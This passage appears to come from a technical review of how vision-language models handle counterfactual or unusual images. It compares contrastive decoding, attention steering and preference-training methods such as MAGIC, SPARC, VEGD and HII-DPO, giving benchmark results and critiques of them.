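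On DRBench's bias subset and the questions where rewording changed the answer, MAGIC raised Qwen2-VL's score from 14.5% to 33.1% with an average of 4.9 runs per question. SCI<sub>7</sub> reached 31.7% with seven runs. On the newer Qwen3-VL, MAGIC raised the score from 12.6% to 31.8% with an average of 2.9 runs, while VCD reached only 14.3%. The objection about the choice of questions applies here too.

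The complete datasets behind DRBench are more informative. One, ViLP, tests whether models give the common answer when the correct answer for the picture is a rare one. Another, MME, is a general set of yes/no questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, ViLP | LLaVA-NeXT, MME | Qwen2-VL, ViLP | Qwen2-VL, MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 51.5 | 79.6 | 56.5 | 87.9 |
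| VCD | 54.3 | 78.1 | 57.9 | 86.4 |
| M3ID | 54.0 | 78.6 | 57.8 | 86.1 |
| SCI<sub>5</sub> | 53.1 | 80.2 | 58.1 | 87.4 |
| MAGIC | 52.8 | 80.6 | 56.5 | 88.3 |

The ViLP result for LLaVA-NeXT is perhaps the best evidence that contrastive decoding can help with counterfactual images. The model used greedy decoding by default, so the gain doesn't come from a weak sampling baseline. ViLP's questions are open-ended, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain it either. But the gain is small. The accuracy figures imply a total of about 720 ViLP questions. With VCD, LLaVA-NeXT answered 20 more of them correctly and Qwen2-VL answered 10 more. On MME, each model answered 28 fewer questions correctly with VCD.

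SCI<sub>5</sub> and MAGIC largely avoided the losses on MME, but they weren't much better than VCD on strange images. MAGIC didn't change Qwen2-VL's accuracy on ViLP. So although MAGIC scored higher on DRBench, it had no clear advantage on counterfactual images.

Tang and colleagues report that the extra runs also slow decoding. If the computer processes the runs together, SCI<sub>3</sub> takes about 1.3 times as long as ordinary decoding and SCI<sub>7</sub> about 2.5 times as long. If it processes them one after another, SCI<sub>3</sub> takes about 3 times as long and SCI<sub>7</sub> about 6.7 times as long.

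Gu and colleagues' measurements suggest why a contrastive correction that helps with strange pictures can do harm elsewhere. On questions chosen for their bias, the correction helped even when the leading answer was well ahead. On ordinary questions, it became harmful as soon as the lead was more than slight, because most close decisions there had nothing to do with the prior. MAGIC applies the correction only when the lead is below a threshold, which they therefore lowered for Qwen2-VL from 3.25 to 0.5 when they moved from DRBench to the full datasets. The same difficulty arises within a single description. Even for the picture of Einstein with a smartphone, most of the words concern ordinary things, and the program can't identify in advance which word is the exception.

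MAGIC cannot yet generate plain image descriptions because it needs a fixed list of possible answers, and Gu and colleagues leave free-form captions to later work. VCD and SID can generate such descriptions, so an experiment could count the unusual elements mentioned with each method, using greedy decoding as the baseline.

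## Steering attention and internal activations towards the image

Steering changes a model's computation, whereas contrastive decoding corrects the scores after the model has computed them. Steering usually changes attention, the step that brings information from earlier in the sequence into the prediction of the next word. Each layer of the model has several attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every image patch (a small square of the picture) and every earlier word, then adds up their contents in proportion to the weights.

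Softmax converts raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Adding log 3 to the raw scores of some patches triples their weight relative to everything else. If the patches showing Einstein's smartphone had 10% of a head's attention before, they would have 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% afterwards.

Some methods raise the attention weight of image patches throughout the model, and others change only selected attention heads. A third approach instead adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations that one layer passes to the next.

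None of the studies in this section counted how often a plain description mentions an unusual element. The studies that used strange pictures scored a single next word or a short answer, while those with longer descriptions used comic strips or ordinary photographs.

### Heads that favour the usual or the depicted word

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* looks for the attention heads that matter when an image contradicts what a model expects. For each image in WHOOPS!, GPT-4o wrote a neutral sentence that stops just before the unusual element. For an image of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the", which would usually end with "moon" rather than "sun". The study discarded cases where a model preferred the depicted word even without the image, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B.

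When given the image, LLaVA-NeXT still scored the usual word above the depicted one in 27% of cases. For Gemma3, the paper reports 24% in one passage and 18% in another. Both models therefore already scored the depicted word higher in most cases before any steering.

The study then applied the logit lens to each head to see which of the two words its output supported. It selected the 20 heads that most consistently supported the usual word and the 20 that most consistently supported the depicted one, out of 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma3. Most of the selected heads were in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that supported the depicted word gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those that supported the usual word.

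To steer the model, the program changed both groups of heads at the last position before the missing word. It multiplied attention to the image in the "depicted" heads by 1 − λ and attention to the text in the "usual" heads by 1 + λ, so a negative λ favours the image. At λ = −3, the strongest setting in that direction, these factors are 4 and −2. Ordinary attention weights can't be negative, so this is a much stronger change than redirecting attention.

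*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* reports its largest shifts from steering towards the model's prior, which would make descriptions worse. This raised how often LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word from 27% to 74%, and raised Gemma3's rate to 83%. Steering towards the image lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate from 27% to 16%, correcting about two in five of its errors.

Applying the same change to 100 random heads had no substantial effect, so the result is good evidence that these particular heads influence the choice between the two words. It is weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the strongest push towards the prior also made the usual word a less likely output. The usual word ranked above the depicted word more often, but the usual word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st.

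As another control, the study blocked the "depicted" heads from attending to the image at the last position and gave the models POPE's yes/no questions about objects. Accuracy stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma3, while removing the image reduced both to 50%. The paper concludes that these heads matter specifically when the image and the prior conflict. But other heads may have compensated, since only 20 heads lost access to the image.

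The same heads may not work for every kind of oddity. When the study repeated its search on photographs of recoloured objects, 13 of the 20 "depicted" heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were the same as before. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also found a small set of influential heads, in models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. In its account, models give the visual answer by default and these heads bring in the prior, which would make weakening them a natural remedy. However, *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports experiments on text-only models in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict and the effects of several interventions were not additive.

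The "depicted" heads might also help to locate an unusual object. In 20 pictures, they typically attended to the object 4.4 times as strongly as to the background in Gemma3, and twice as strongly in LLaVA-NeXT. For random heads the ratio was about 1. But the sentence had already led the model to the unusual element, so the "depicted" heads may not single it out when the prompt just asks for a description. The study generated some captions under steering, but only to check their fluency. The captions stayed coherent up to a steering strength of 3 and often broke down into repeated fragments beyond 10.

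### A steering vector from two questions

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, edited photographs of familiar objects on white backgrounds. They recoloured 575 objects, such as a strawberry made blue, and created 877 pictures in which two objects have the wrong relative size, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

They then asked about each edited picture in two ways. The right answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, and the right answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is still red. At each layer *l*, they recorded the activations *h* at the last position of the prompt, subtracted those for "most" from those for "this", and averaged the result over all *D* pictures:

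$$S_l = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( h_{l,i}^{\text{this}} - h_{l,i}^{\text{most}} \right)$$

Adding this vector to the activations makes the model rely more on the image, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on its prior. Adding it worked best across a few middle or late layers, such as layers 16 to 19 for colour in LLaVA-NeXT.

Averaged over three models with 7 billion parameters, the vector changed 92.5% of the usual answers about colour and 74.6% of those about size to match what the image showed. Steering from the depicted answer to the usual one worked less often, with success rates between 28% and 57%.

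These percentages cover only cases in which the model first gave the usual answer, and there may have been few errors to correct. Without steering, the models correctly answered more than 80% of the "this" questions about edited pictures, and their remaining colour errors were mostly disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. Most of the usual answers that the vector changed were therefore presumably answers to the "most" question, for which "red" was correct, so steering made them worse.

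The experiment shows that adding a single direction to the activations can control which source a model uses. It provides less evidence about descriptions, because the vector captures the difference between asking about one strawberry and asking about strawberries in general, and a request to describe a picture is already about that picture.

### Pointing attention at a chosen region

A more direct approach is to steer the model's attention to the relevant parts of the image. The CounterCount pictures show familiar things with the wrong number of parts, and annotators marked the parts to be counted. Alzahrani and colleagues first compared how much attention the marked parts received before right and wrong answers. It was 35% higher before right answers in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma 3 4B.

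That difference alone can't show that attention caused the right answers, so they doubled or tripled the relative weight of the marked patches in 5% to 10% of the attention heads. In some runs, they also hid the rest of the image from those heads. Across 14 open models, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.3 points, and the share of answers that gave the usual but wrong count fell by 4.0 points.

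Redirecting attention adds no visual detail, so the gain suggests the models had been underusing detail they already had. The gain is probably an overestimate, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model, which they describe as an upper bound. Gemma 4 31B, initially the most accurate open model, gained only 0.9 points, or five of the 554 pictures.

The gain from steering is also no larger than that from simpler methods. Telling the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, without any marked regions or access to the models' internals. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised it by the same amount. Both figures are averages over 16 models, so the comparison with steering is approximate.

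CounterCount's questions already name the part to count, but to fix an omission, steering would have to change what the model writes about. Gandikota and Bau (2026) show in *Gaze Heads* that this is possible. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and looked for heads whose attention moved to the panel in question, selecting the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads. When the model narrated a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

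Gandikota and Bau then restricted the image attention of these heads to one panel and asked what was happening "in this panel", without saying which. The model described the chosen panel in 79.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. When asked about the main event of the strip, it described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. Restricting random heads instead did not redirect the answers, and restricting every head produced gibberish. When they switched to another panel midway through a description, the model finished its current point and moved to the new panel within a few words.

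This is the clearest evidence in these studies that attention can determine which part of an image a model describes. The method also worked for chosen regions in COCO photographs and in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, although some other model families had no comparable set of heads. The main tests used large, distinct panels, so it is unclear whether the method could make a model mention something as small as a phone in a hand. Even if it directed the model's attention to the phone, the model might still misidentify it.

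### Why more attention can mean fewer objects

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Attention Never Fades* that giving every image patch more weight, to make a model rely more on the image, can make its descriptions less complete. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to "describe this image in detail" for sets of 500 COCO photographs and checked which of the annotated objects each description named. Their precision and recall scores count only objects.

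| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| Volcano | 87.6 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| OPERA | 84.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| VCD | 83.2 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

PAI gives all image patches more weight and changes the decoding. It had the highest precision but lost 7 points of recall. Volcano, in which the model criticises and revises its first description, gained less precision and lost less recall. Jung and colleagues conclude that earlier remedies for hallucination gain precision but lose recall. In their table, this is true of PAI and Volcano, but the decoding methods OPERA and VCD lost a little of both.

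This matters a great deal for unusual elements. A study that measured only hallucinations would have ranked PAI first, although PAI's descriptions left out more of what was in the images.

Jung and colleagues examined 3,000 captions to find out why. Normally, the model's attention moves around the picture as it writes, but when they boosted every patch, it hardly changed from word to word. The boost grows with a patch's existing score, so it reinforces patches that always attract attention, including irrelevant background. They also found that as a caption gets longer, the image receives a smaller share of attention, and the attention still on the image becomes less focused.

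Their own method, SPARC (Selective Progressive Attention ReCalibration), boosts only patches whose attention has just risen. For each patch, it compares the current attention *a* with a running average *ā* of the attention at earlier words:

$$r = \frac{a - \bar{a}}{\bar{a}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, SPARC selects a patch if *r* exceeds 1.5, meaning that the patch's attention is more than 2.5 times its average. If attention to the patch with Einstein's phone averages 0.2% and jumps to 0.6%, *r* is 2, and SPARC multiplies the patch's contribution by 1.1 for the rest of the description. The increases accumulate, so a patch selected five times counts about 1.6 times as much as before.

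SPARC raised precision by 3 points and recall by only half a point, but every other method in the table lowered recall. When GPT-4o scored descriptions against detailed human ones, SPARC raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 56.4 to 61.5, but the stronger Qwen2-VL's only from 78.3 to 79.7. In a comparison of 100 captions, people judged SPARC's more complete but slightly less precise than those from the simple boost.

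All of these pictures were ordinary, so the recall figures don't show whether SPARC helps with unusual elements. SPARC can strengthen the phone's influence only after the phone has attracted some attention, because a patch that attracts none won't pass the threshold.

### Decoding guided by evidence in the image

Two methods from late 2026 combine steering with a contrast between two predictions. One is Visual Evidence-Guided Decoding (VEGD), from *Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). After the model reads the picture and the prompt, VEGD picks six middle-layer heads whose attention to the image is strong and compact. It combines their attention into a map of the region that seems relevant to the prompt. It then covers this region in a second copy of the picture and runs the model on both copies, steering attention towards the same place in each. If the predictions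 clearly differ, VEGD subtracts the covered copy's scores from the original's, as in ordinary contrastive decoding. Otherwise it adds them.

Li and colleagues motivate this with a causal experiment. They took 63 cases in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly denied that an object was present, and matched each with a correct "yes" for the same type of object. If the model uses an object to answer, covering it should lower the model's preference for "yes" more than covering an equal area elsewhere. The extra drop was 3.32 logits for the correct answers but only 0.57 for the errors, so the model had made little use of the objects it denied.

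They also examined 136 cases in which the model described an object that wasn't in the image. Covering the real object that had received the most attention corrected 23.5% of these errors, while covering a control area corrected 2.2%. Some hallucinations therefore come from misreading something in the picture, and increasing attention to the image could make those worse.

In descriptions of up to 128 tokens, VEGD lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object from 53.0% to 48.4% and raised recall from 71.1% to 78.6%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, that share fell from 31.2% to 26.2%, and recall hardly changed.

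These gains are hard to interpret because the baseline was random sampling. When the two runs agree, VEGD adds three times the second run's scores to the first's. If the scores are identical, this multiplies them by four, which by itself raises a 60% chance of choosing the better of two words to 84%. VEGD also applies a plausibility constraint of 0.4, much stricter than the usual 0.1. In Bendre and colleagues' experiment, switching Qwen2.5-VL from random sampling to greedy decoding lowered the same measure by 8.4 points, while VEGD lowered it by 5 in its own experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways, but VEGD needs a comparison with greedy decoding.

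The attention steering itself also seems to have contributed little. In LLaVA-1.5's shorter descriptions, the covered copy and the combined scores lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 25.2% to 21.4%. Adding attention steering to both runs lowered it to 20.6%, or four fewer captions out of 500.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, report a similar pattern for Saliency-Driven Perceptual Realignment (SDPR). They observe that some heads give much of their attention to background patches with no useful content. In LLaVA-1.5, the ten most attended patches received 36% of the attention before hallucinated answers and 20% before correct ones. SDPR reduces this attention, strengthens the stored information about patches that match the prompt, and then contrasts the resulting prediction with one that relies more on the prior.

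Among LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of up to 32 tokens, the first two steps lowered the share that mentioned an object not in the image only from 10.8% to 10.2%. The contrastive step alone lowered it to 8.4%, and all three steps together lowered it to 7.2%. Chen and colleagues report precision but not recall, so we can't tell from their results whether the descriptions also left out more of the objects that were in the image.

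SDPR's first step could reduce attention to small unusual objects. It replaces the attention on a suspicious patch with the average over a square of nine patches, on the assumption that an isolated peak is probably meaningless. If one patch has 9% of the attention and its neighbours have none, its share falls to 1% before rescaling. This rule would treat a phone that fills a single patch the same way as a useless piece of background.

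### What these methods need to know in advance

All of these methods require access to the model's internal computation, so developers can use them on open models but not on GPT, Claude or Gemini accessed through an online service.

Choosing the target is harder when the unusual element is unexpected. Alzahrani and colleagues had the counted parts marked by hand, and Gandikota and Bau chose the panel. A user who could supply the region would already know where the unusual element was and could ask about it directly.

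Once researchers have found the selected attention heads in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* or the vector in *Pixels Versus Priors*, they can use them without marking a region of the image. But finding them required pictures for which both the usual answer and the depicted answer were known. Steering a description would also require choosing whether to steer every word or only some. Neither study measured whether steering towards the image makes a model falsely report unusual elements in ordinary pictures.

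SPARC, VEGD and SDPR choose the region automatically, but they base the choice on which patches attract attention or match the prompt. "Describe this image" doesn't name anything specific for VEGD to locate, unlike "Is there a phone?" VEGD also makes its map only once, before the first word, so it doesn't help the model describe any region that the map misses.

A developer could direct the attention heads that Gandikota and Bau found to each part of a picture in turn, though this is untested. The model would then have to write about the hand that holds the phone, even though nobody had identified it as unusual. The text would be long, and the developer could get much the same effect by asking for a separate description of each part.

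## Training on counterfactual and synthetic strange images

Unlike prompts, contrastive decoding and steering, training changes a model's parameters, so it could permanently weaken a prior and teach the model to mention exceptions unprompted. But it requires strange pictures with accurate text, and both are scarce.

Some of the studies below scored plain descriptions, but they either counted mentions of objects that weren't in the image or compared the wording with human captions, so their results don't show what share of unusual elements a description mentions. The other results are for answers to questions.

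### What people leave out of captions

Kamath and colleagues studied four things that caption writers tend to omit: spatial relations, counts, absences, and what happened before or will happen next. They searched large caption collections for keywords and checked samples by hand. In LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, they estimate that 0.1% of captions state a spatial relation, 1.7% a count and 0.1% an absence. People write captions much as they talk, so they leave out details they have no reason to mention, such as the absence of parrots in a picture of a dog and a cat.

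A larger collection contains the same habits. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of CLIP trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. Greater scale did not improve spatial or temporal scores and barely helped with negation. It did help with counting, but they project that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. The CLIP models in their main comparison scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on spatial questions, where guessing would score 25%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Some models that write text did far better, such as GPT-4o, which scored 91.5%. Its developer has not disclosed the training data, so it is unclear whether scale or better-chosen data made the difference.

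Kamath and colleagues then asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and they wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of statement. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Kind of statement | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
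| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions. According to the paper, they produced two to three times as many counting and spatial statements as COCO's instructions did. The table supports this for spatial statements (2.1 and 2.6 times), but the increase for counting was smaller (1.7 and 1.9 times). Neither asking for one kind of statement nor requiring longer captions did much to increase the kinds that the instructions did not mention.

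People tend to mention strange things without such instructions, as the experiment on object colours showed. Missing things may be an exception, because people seldom state an absence, such as a lift having no button for the second floor, unless someone asks. This might help explain why models in *CAVE* did so badly on missing things, although Kamath and colleagues did not study oddities.

They also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to test whether a better mix of data helps a model. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the experiment supports changing the mix but does not test captions written under the new instructions.

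### How researchers make strange pictures

In most recipes, a language model invents a scene, an image generator draws it, and people discard the failures. Having a VLM caption existing strange pictures instead could put the model's own prior-driven errors into the training data. Kamath and colleagues found a related problem in LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which GPT-4 had written. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the examples, but they estimated that only 6.0% contained a real count of something visible. Many of the other examples with counting words were wrong.

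*COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) introduced an early automatic method for creating counterfactual images. It replaced one noun in a COCO caption with a word suggested by a language model, for example changing a child holding a remote to a child holding a toy. It then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create an image for each caption, with a technique that kept the rest of the scene similar. It generated 100 pairs of images for each pair of captions and used CLIP to choose the best pair. People matched 73% of the resulting 34,820 images to the right caption, but only 67% of those generated from altered captions.

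Despite the name, few of these pictures are likely to show anything unexpected. When several replacement nouns were possible, the program chose the caption that another language model scored as most predictable, which favours the toy over something like a lobster. The collection can train a model to notice small differences between pictures, but gives it little practice with strange ones.

Lin and colleagues aimed for strangeness directly in ContraSense. GPT-4.1 tended to repeat the same objects when it chose freely, so their program drew one object at random from 240 categories and let GPT-4.1 choose the other. GPT-4.1 then wrote a caption that broke at least one of five kinds of expectation:

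- an unlikely setting, such as a boat in a bathroom
- a wrong attribute, such as a black banana
- a wrong size, such as a cat towering over buildings
- a physical impossibility, such as a glass of water floating in mid-air
- a state or use that conflicts with what the object is, such as a burning ice cube

It also wrote six multiple-choice questions about each scene. The image generator FLUX.1-dev made pictures from the captions. Five people then checked the 18,000 candidates, corrected some of the questions and kept 4,698 of the candidates. They removed questions that gave away the answer, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger", and pictures that didn't match their captions.

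*Through the Looking Glass* (2025) used examples from WHOOPS! to prompt a language model for new situations and had DALL-E 3 draw them. Here too, most candidates failed, and only 824 of 2,000 passed filtering. Image generators presumably have priors of their own, so a request for a three-legged peacock will often produce one with two legs.

Filtering also affects what a model can learn. Lin and colleagues removed images in which the part relevant to the answer was small or was not the main subject. This makes the test clear, but a model trained on such pictures would get no practice with small or secondary details, such as a phone in a hand. Generated pictures also contain oddities that nobody intended. *CAVE* found that many of the apparent false alarms on WHOOPS! concerned flaws from image generation, such as writing in a non-existent script. Training captions that omit those flaws may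 teach the model to ignore some of the strange things it sees.

### Fine-tuning on captions of strange scenes

ContraSense has so far been used only for testing, but Bitton-Guetta and colleagues trained BLIP2 on WHOOPS! in 2023. They split its 500 images into five parts and trained the model five times, each time using 60% of the images for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They adjusted only the network that connects the image encoder to the language model, training it on all the tasks together.

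| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Telling weird images from normal ones | 50% | 73% |
| Explanations of the oddity that people accepted | 0% | 27% |
| Captions, CIDEr score | 120 | 177 |
| Answers to questions, exact wording required | 15% | 21% |
| Answers to questions, paraphrases allowed | 55% | 57% |

The caption result is the most relevant here because the prompt doesn't indicate that anything is strange. The human captions name both clashing elements, so a caption that mentions Einstein's smartphone should score higher on CIDEr than one that omits it.

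But the model also learned these annotators' writing style, which raises CIDEr whether or not the caption mentions the oddity. The question-answering scores suggest that this accounts for much of the gain. Accuracy rose by 6 points when only the exact wording counted, but by only 2 when paraphrases counted too. Training with blank images produced a CIDEr score of just 2, so the model needed the pictures, though this doesn't show that it recognized more in them than before. People rated only the captions BLIP2 wrote before training, so it is unclear how many more oddities the later captions mentioned.

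The improvement in telling weird images from normal ones is easier to interpret because the model began at chance. The test included a normal version of each weird picture, so the model couldn't have reached 73% by calling everything weird. The published figure doesn't separate the remaining errors into misses and false alarms.

### Training on preferences between answers

Fine-tuning of this kind shows a model only good captions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it what to avoid, by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let *v* be the image, *x* the prompt, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred answer and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one. The training program compares the probability π<sub>θ</sub> that the model now gives each answer with the probability π<sub>ref</sub> from a frozen copy made before training:

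$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,v)}\right)$$

The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in probability counts. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

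In the simplified Einstein example, the frozen copy gives "smartphone" 27% and "notebook" 73%. The model starts identical to the copy, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the first logarithm becomes log(0.60/0.27) = 0.80 and the second becomes log(0.40/0.73) = −0.60. With β = 1, the difference is 1.40, σ(1.40) is 0.80, and the loss falls to 0.22.

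The model could lower the loss just as well without looking at the picture, by learning that sentences about Einstein end in "smartphone". It would then falsely report a smartphone in the normal version too. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) also objects that, with microscope slides of tissue, the loss can fall without the model using the slide. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) adds that the two answers often differ in wording and style, so the model may learn which phrasing to prefer and little about the image.

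### Changing the image and keeping the answer

One remedy is to use the same answer twice and change the picture. The sentence about the smartphone should become more likely with the picture that shows one, *v*<sup>+</sup>, and less likely with a picture that doesn't, *v*<sup>−</sup>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v^-)}\right)$$

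If the model doubles the probability of "smartphone" for both pictures, the two terms rise equally and the loss stays the same, so the model can lower the loss only by treating the pictures differently.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, applied this idea in a method called Image-DPO, although their printed formula uses the ratios without logarithms. The VLM uses ordinary photographs to write instructions for image generators and editors, then makes up questions and answers about the resulting pictures. The method then blurs, pixelates or edits each picture to produce the rejected version.

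The method was tested on ViLP, a benchmark from the same paper, which has 300 questions with three images each. One image agrees with the usual answer and the other two contradict it. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with a picture of a ring-shaped ball. In one version of the test, the prompt also includes a fact that suggests the usual answer. Because all answers are single words, ViLP measures errors caused by prior expectations, not whether a model leaves unusual details out of a description. On the contradictory images, people scored about 98% and GPT-4o scored 66% with the misleading fact.

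The table shows accuracy on the 600 contradictory images, the score on the general test MM-Vet, and the percentage of captions that named an object not in the image (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, where lower is better). Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | ViLP, misleading fact | ViLP, question only | MM-Vet | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.7 → 34.2 | 37.7 → 39.3 | 31.1 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 45.0 |
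| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 → 38.2 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 36.1 → 37.5 | 48.3 → 42.6 |
| Cambrian-8B | 8.7 → 20.8 | 32.5 → 39.3 | 51.4 → 51.7 | 14.5 → 11.4 |

The gains for the LLaVA models are modest. When the prompt left out the misleading fact, training helped the smaller model answer 10 more of the 600 questions correctly and the larger one 6 more. Cambrian's gain looks much bigger, but before training the model ignored the instruction to answer in one word in 62% of the cases where the prompt included the fact. Luo and colleagues estimate that its accuracy before training would have been about 48% if they had counted its longer correct answers. Training may therefore have mainly improved the form of its answers.

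A control experiment suggests that the change of loss helped. Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same kind of generated material but contrasted answers instead of images. This model scored 31.3% with the misleading fact, compared with 34.2% for Image-DPO. Adding the damaged pictures to the answer-based training did not help (31.0%), so Image-DPO's gain doesn't come simply from training on them.

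The training also showed no sign of increasing errors on ordinary pictures. On images that agree with the usual answer, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 71.3% to 75.0% with the fact and from 65.7% to 68.0% without it. The captions named fewer absent objects, but the main results don't include recall or caption length, so this may be partly because the model mentioned less, as happened when PAI gave every image patch more attention.

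The choice of rejected picture matters because, if every one is blurred, the model can lower the loss by recognising blur. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) object similarly to pictures generated from scratch, which often differ from the original in style and background. They instead made 19,453 pairs by using an editing program to change one detail of a picture and leave the rest alone.

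They also object to the image loss on mathematical grounds. The derivation of DPO assigns each answer a reward that includes a term β log *Z*(*x*, *v*), where *Z* is a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute in practice. When both answers concern the same picture, the two terms are equal and cancel. When the pictures differ, the remainder is

$$\beta \log \frac{Z(x,v^+)}{Z(x,v^-)}$$

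which the image loss ignores, so each training pair has an unknown offset. Deng and colleagues avoid this by putting both pictures in one prompt and telling the model which of them to describe. The two answers then share the same input and the terms cancel again. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the offset is tolerable in practice, since their method improved the models without removing it.

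### Learning to leave out the expected object

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used pictures in which something expected is missing. A program found objects in photographs, covered them up, and asked the model for ten detailed descriptions of each altered picture. It kept the picture if at least five of the ten still mentioned the covered object, such as a sink in a bathroom or a train on a railway line.

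Each training pair consists of two descriptions that the model itself wrote of one of these pictures. They begin with the same text and diverge at one sentence. The rejected sentence names an object that a detection program can't find in the picture, and the preferred sentence names only objects that the program can find. Because both descriptions are of the same image, the loss is the ordinary answer-based one.

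Yang and colleagues tested the result on about 800 new pictures with covered objects, using a yes/no question and a request for a detailed description. All scores in the table are for LLaVA-1.5-7B and are percentages, except the MM-Vet scores, which use that test's own scale. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also trains on pairs of single sentences. For the last column, Yang and colleagues added the image-based loss to SENTINEL, with the original photograph as the preferred picture and the covered version as the rejected one.

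| Measure | Before training | SENTINEL | HII-DPO | SENTINEL with image loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that name the covered object | 68.6 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| "Yes" when asked whether it is visible | 52.2 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 13.5 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| TextVQA, text in images | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

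These are large improvements in plain descriptions, with little decline in performance on general questions. Adding the image loss further reduced false mentions but lowered all four general scores compared with SENTINEL alone. Two earlier methods that contrast images, mDPO and Re-Align, reduced general performance more, scoring 47.3% and 48.0% on TextVQA.

Yang and colleagues attribute this drawback to the loss penalising true statements along with false ones. Suppose the preferred description of a kitchen mentions a table, a window and a sink, and the rejected picture is the same kitchen with the sink covered. The loss makes the whole description less likely for the covered picture, including the true statements about the table and the window. They report that the model becomes more cautious and gives shorter, less detailed answers, though their main results don't include measurements of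 length.

The results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA again show that testing a model with questions is a poor substitute for checking its descriptions. Re-Align gave the fewest wrong "yes" answers, 39.4% against 43.8% for HII-DPO, but it wrongly named the covered object in 51.1% of its descriptions, compared with 17.5% for HII-DPO.

### Two different lessons

HII-DPO teaches a model not to name an expected object that is absent. Describing something unusual also requires naming an unexpected object that is present, and training on the first skill doesn't necessarily improve the second. For example, given an image of Einstein at his desk with a smartphone, a model that has learned not to mention an absent notebook can write only that Einstein is sitting at his desk. This description is more accurate than one that mentions a notebook, but it still omits the smartphone.

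The preferred sentences in HII-DPO don't have to point out that anything is missing. A description of a bathroom that doesn't mention the sink counts as a success, even when the missing sink is what makes the room unusual.

| Data | Avoids naming what is absent | Names the unexpected thing that is present |
|---|---|---|
| WHOOPS! captions | Only indirectly | Yes |
| ContraSense captions (not yet used for training) | Only indirectly | Yes |
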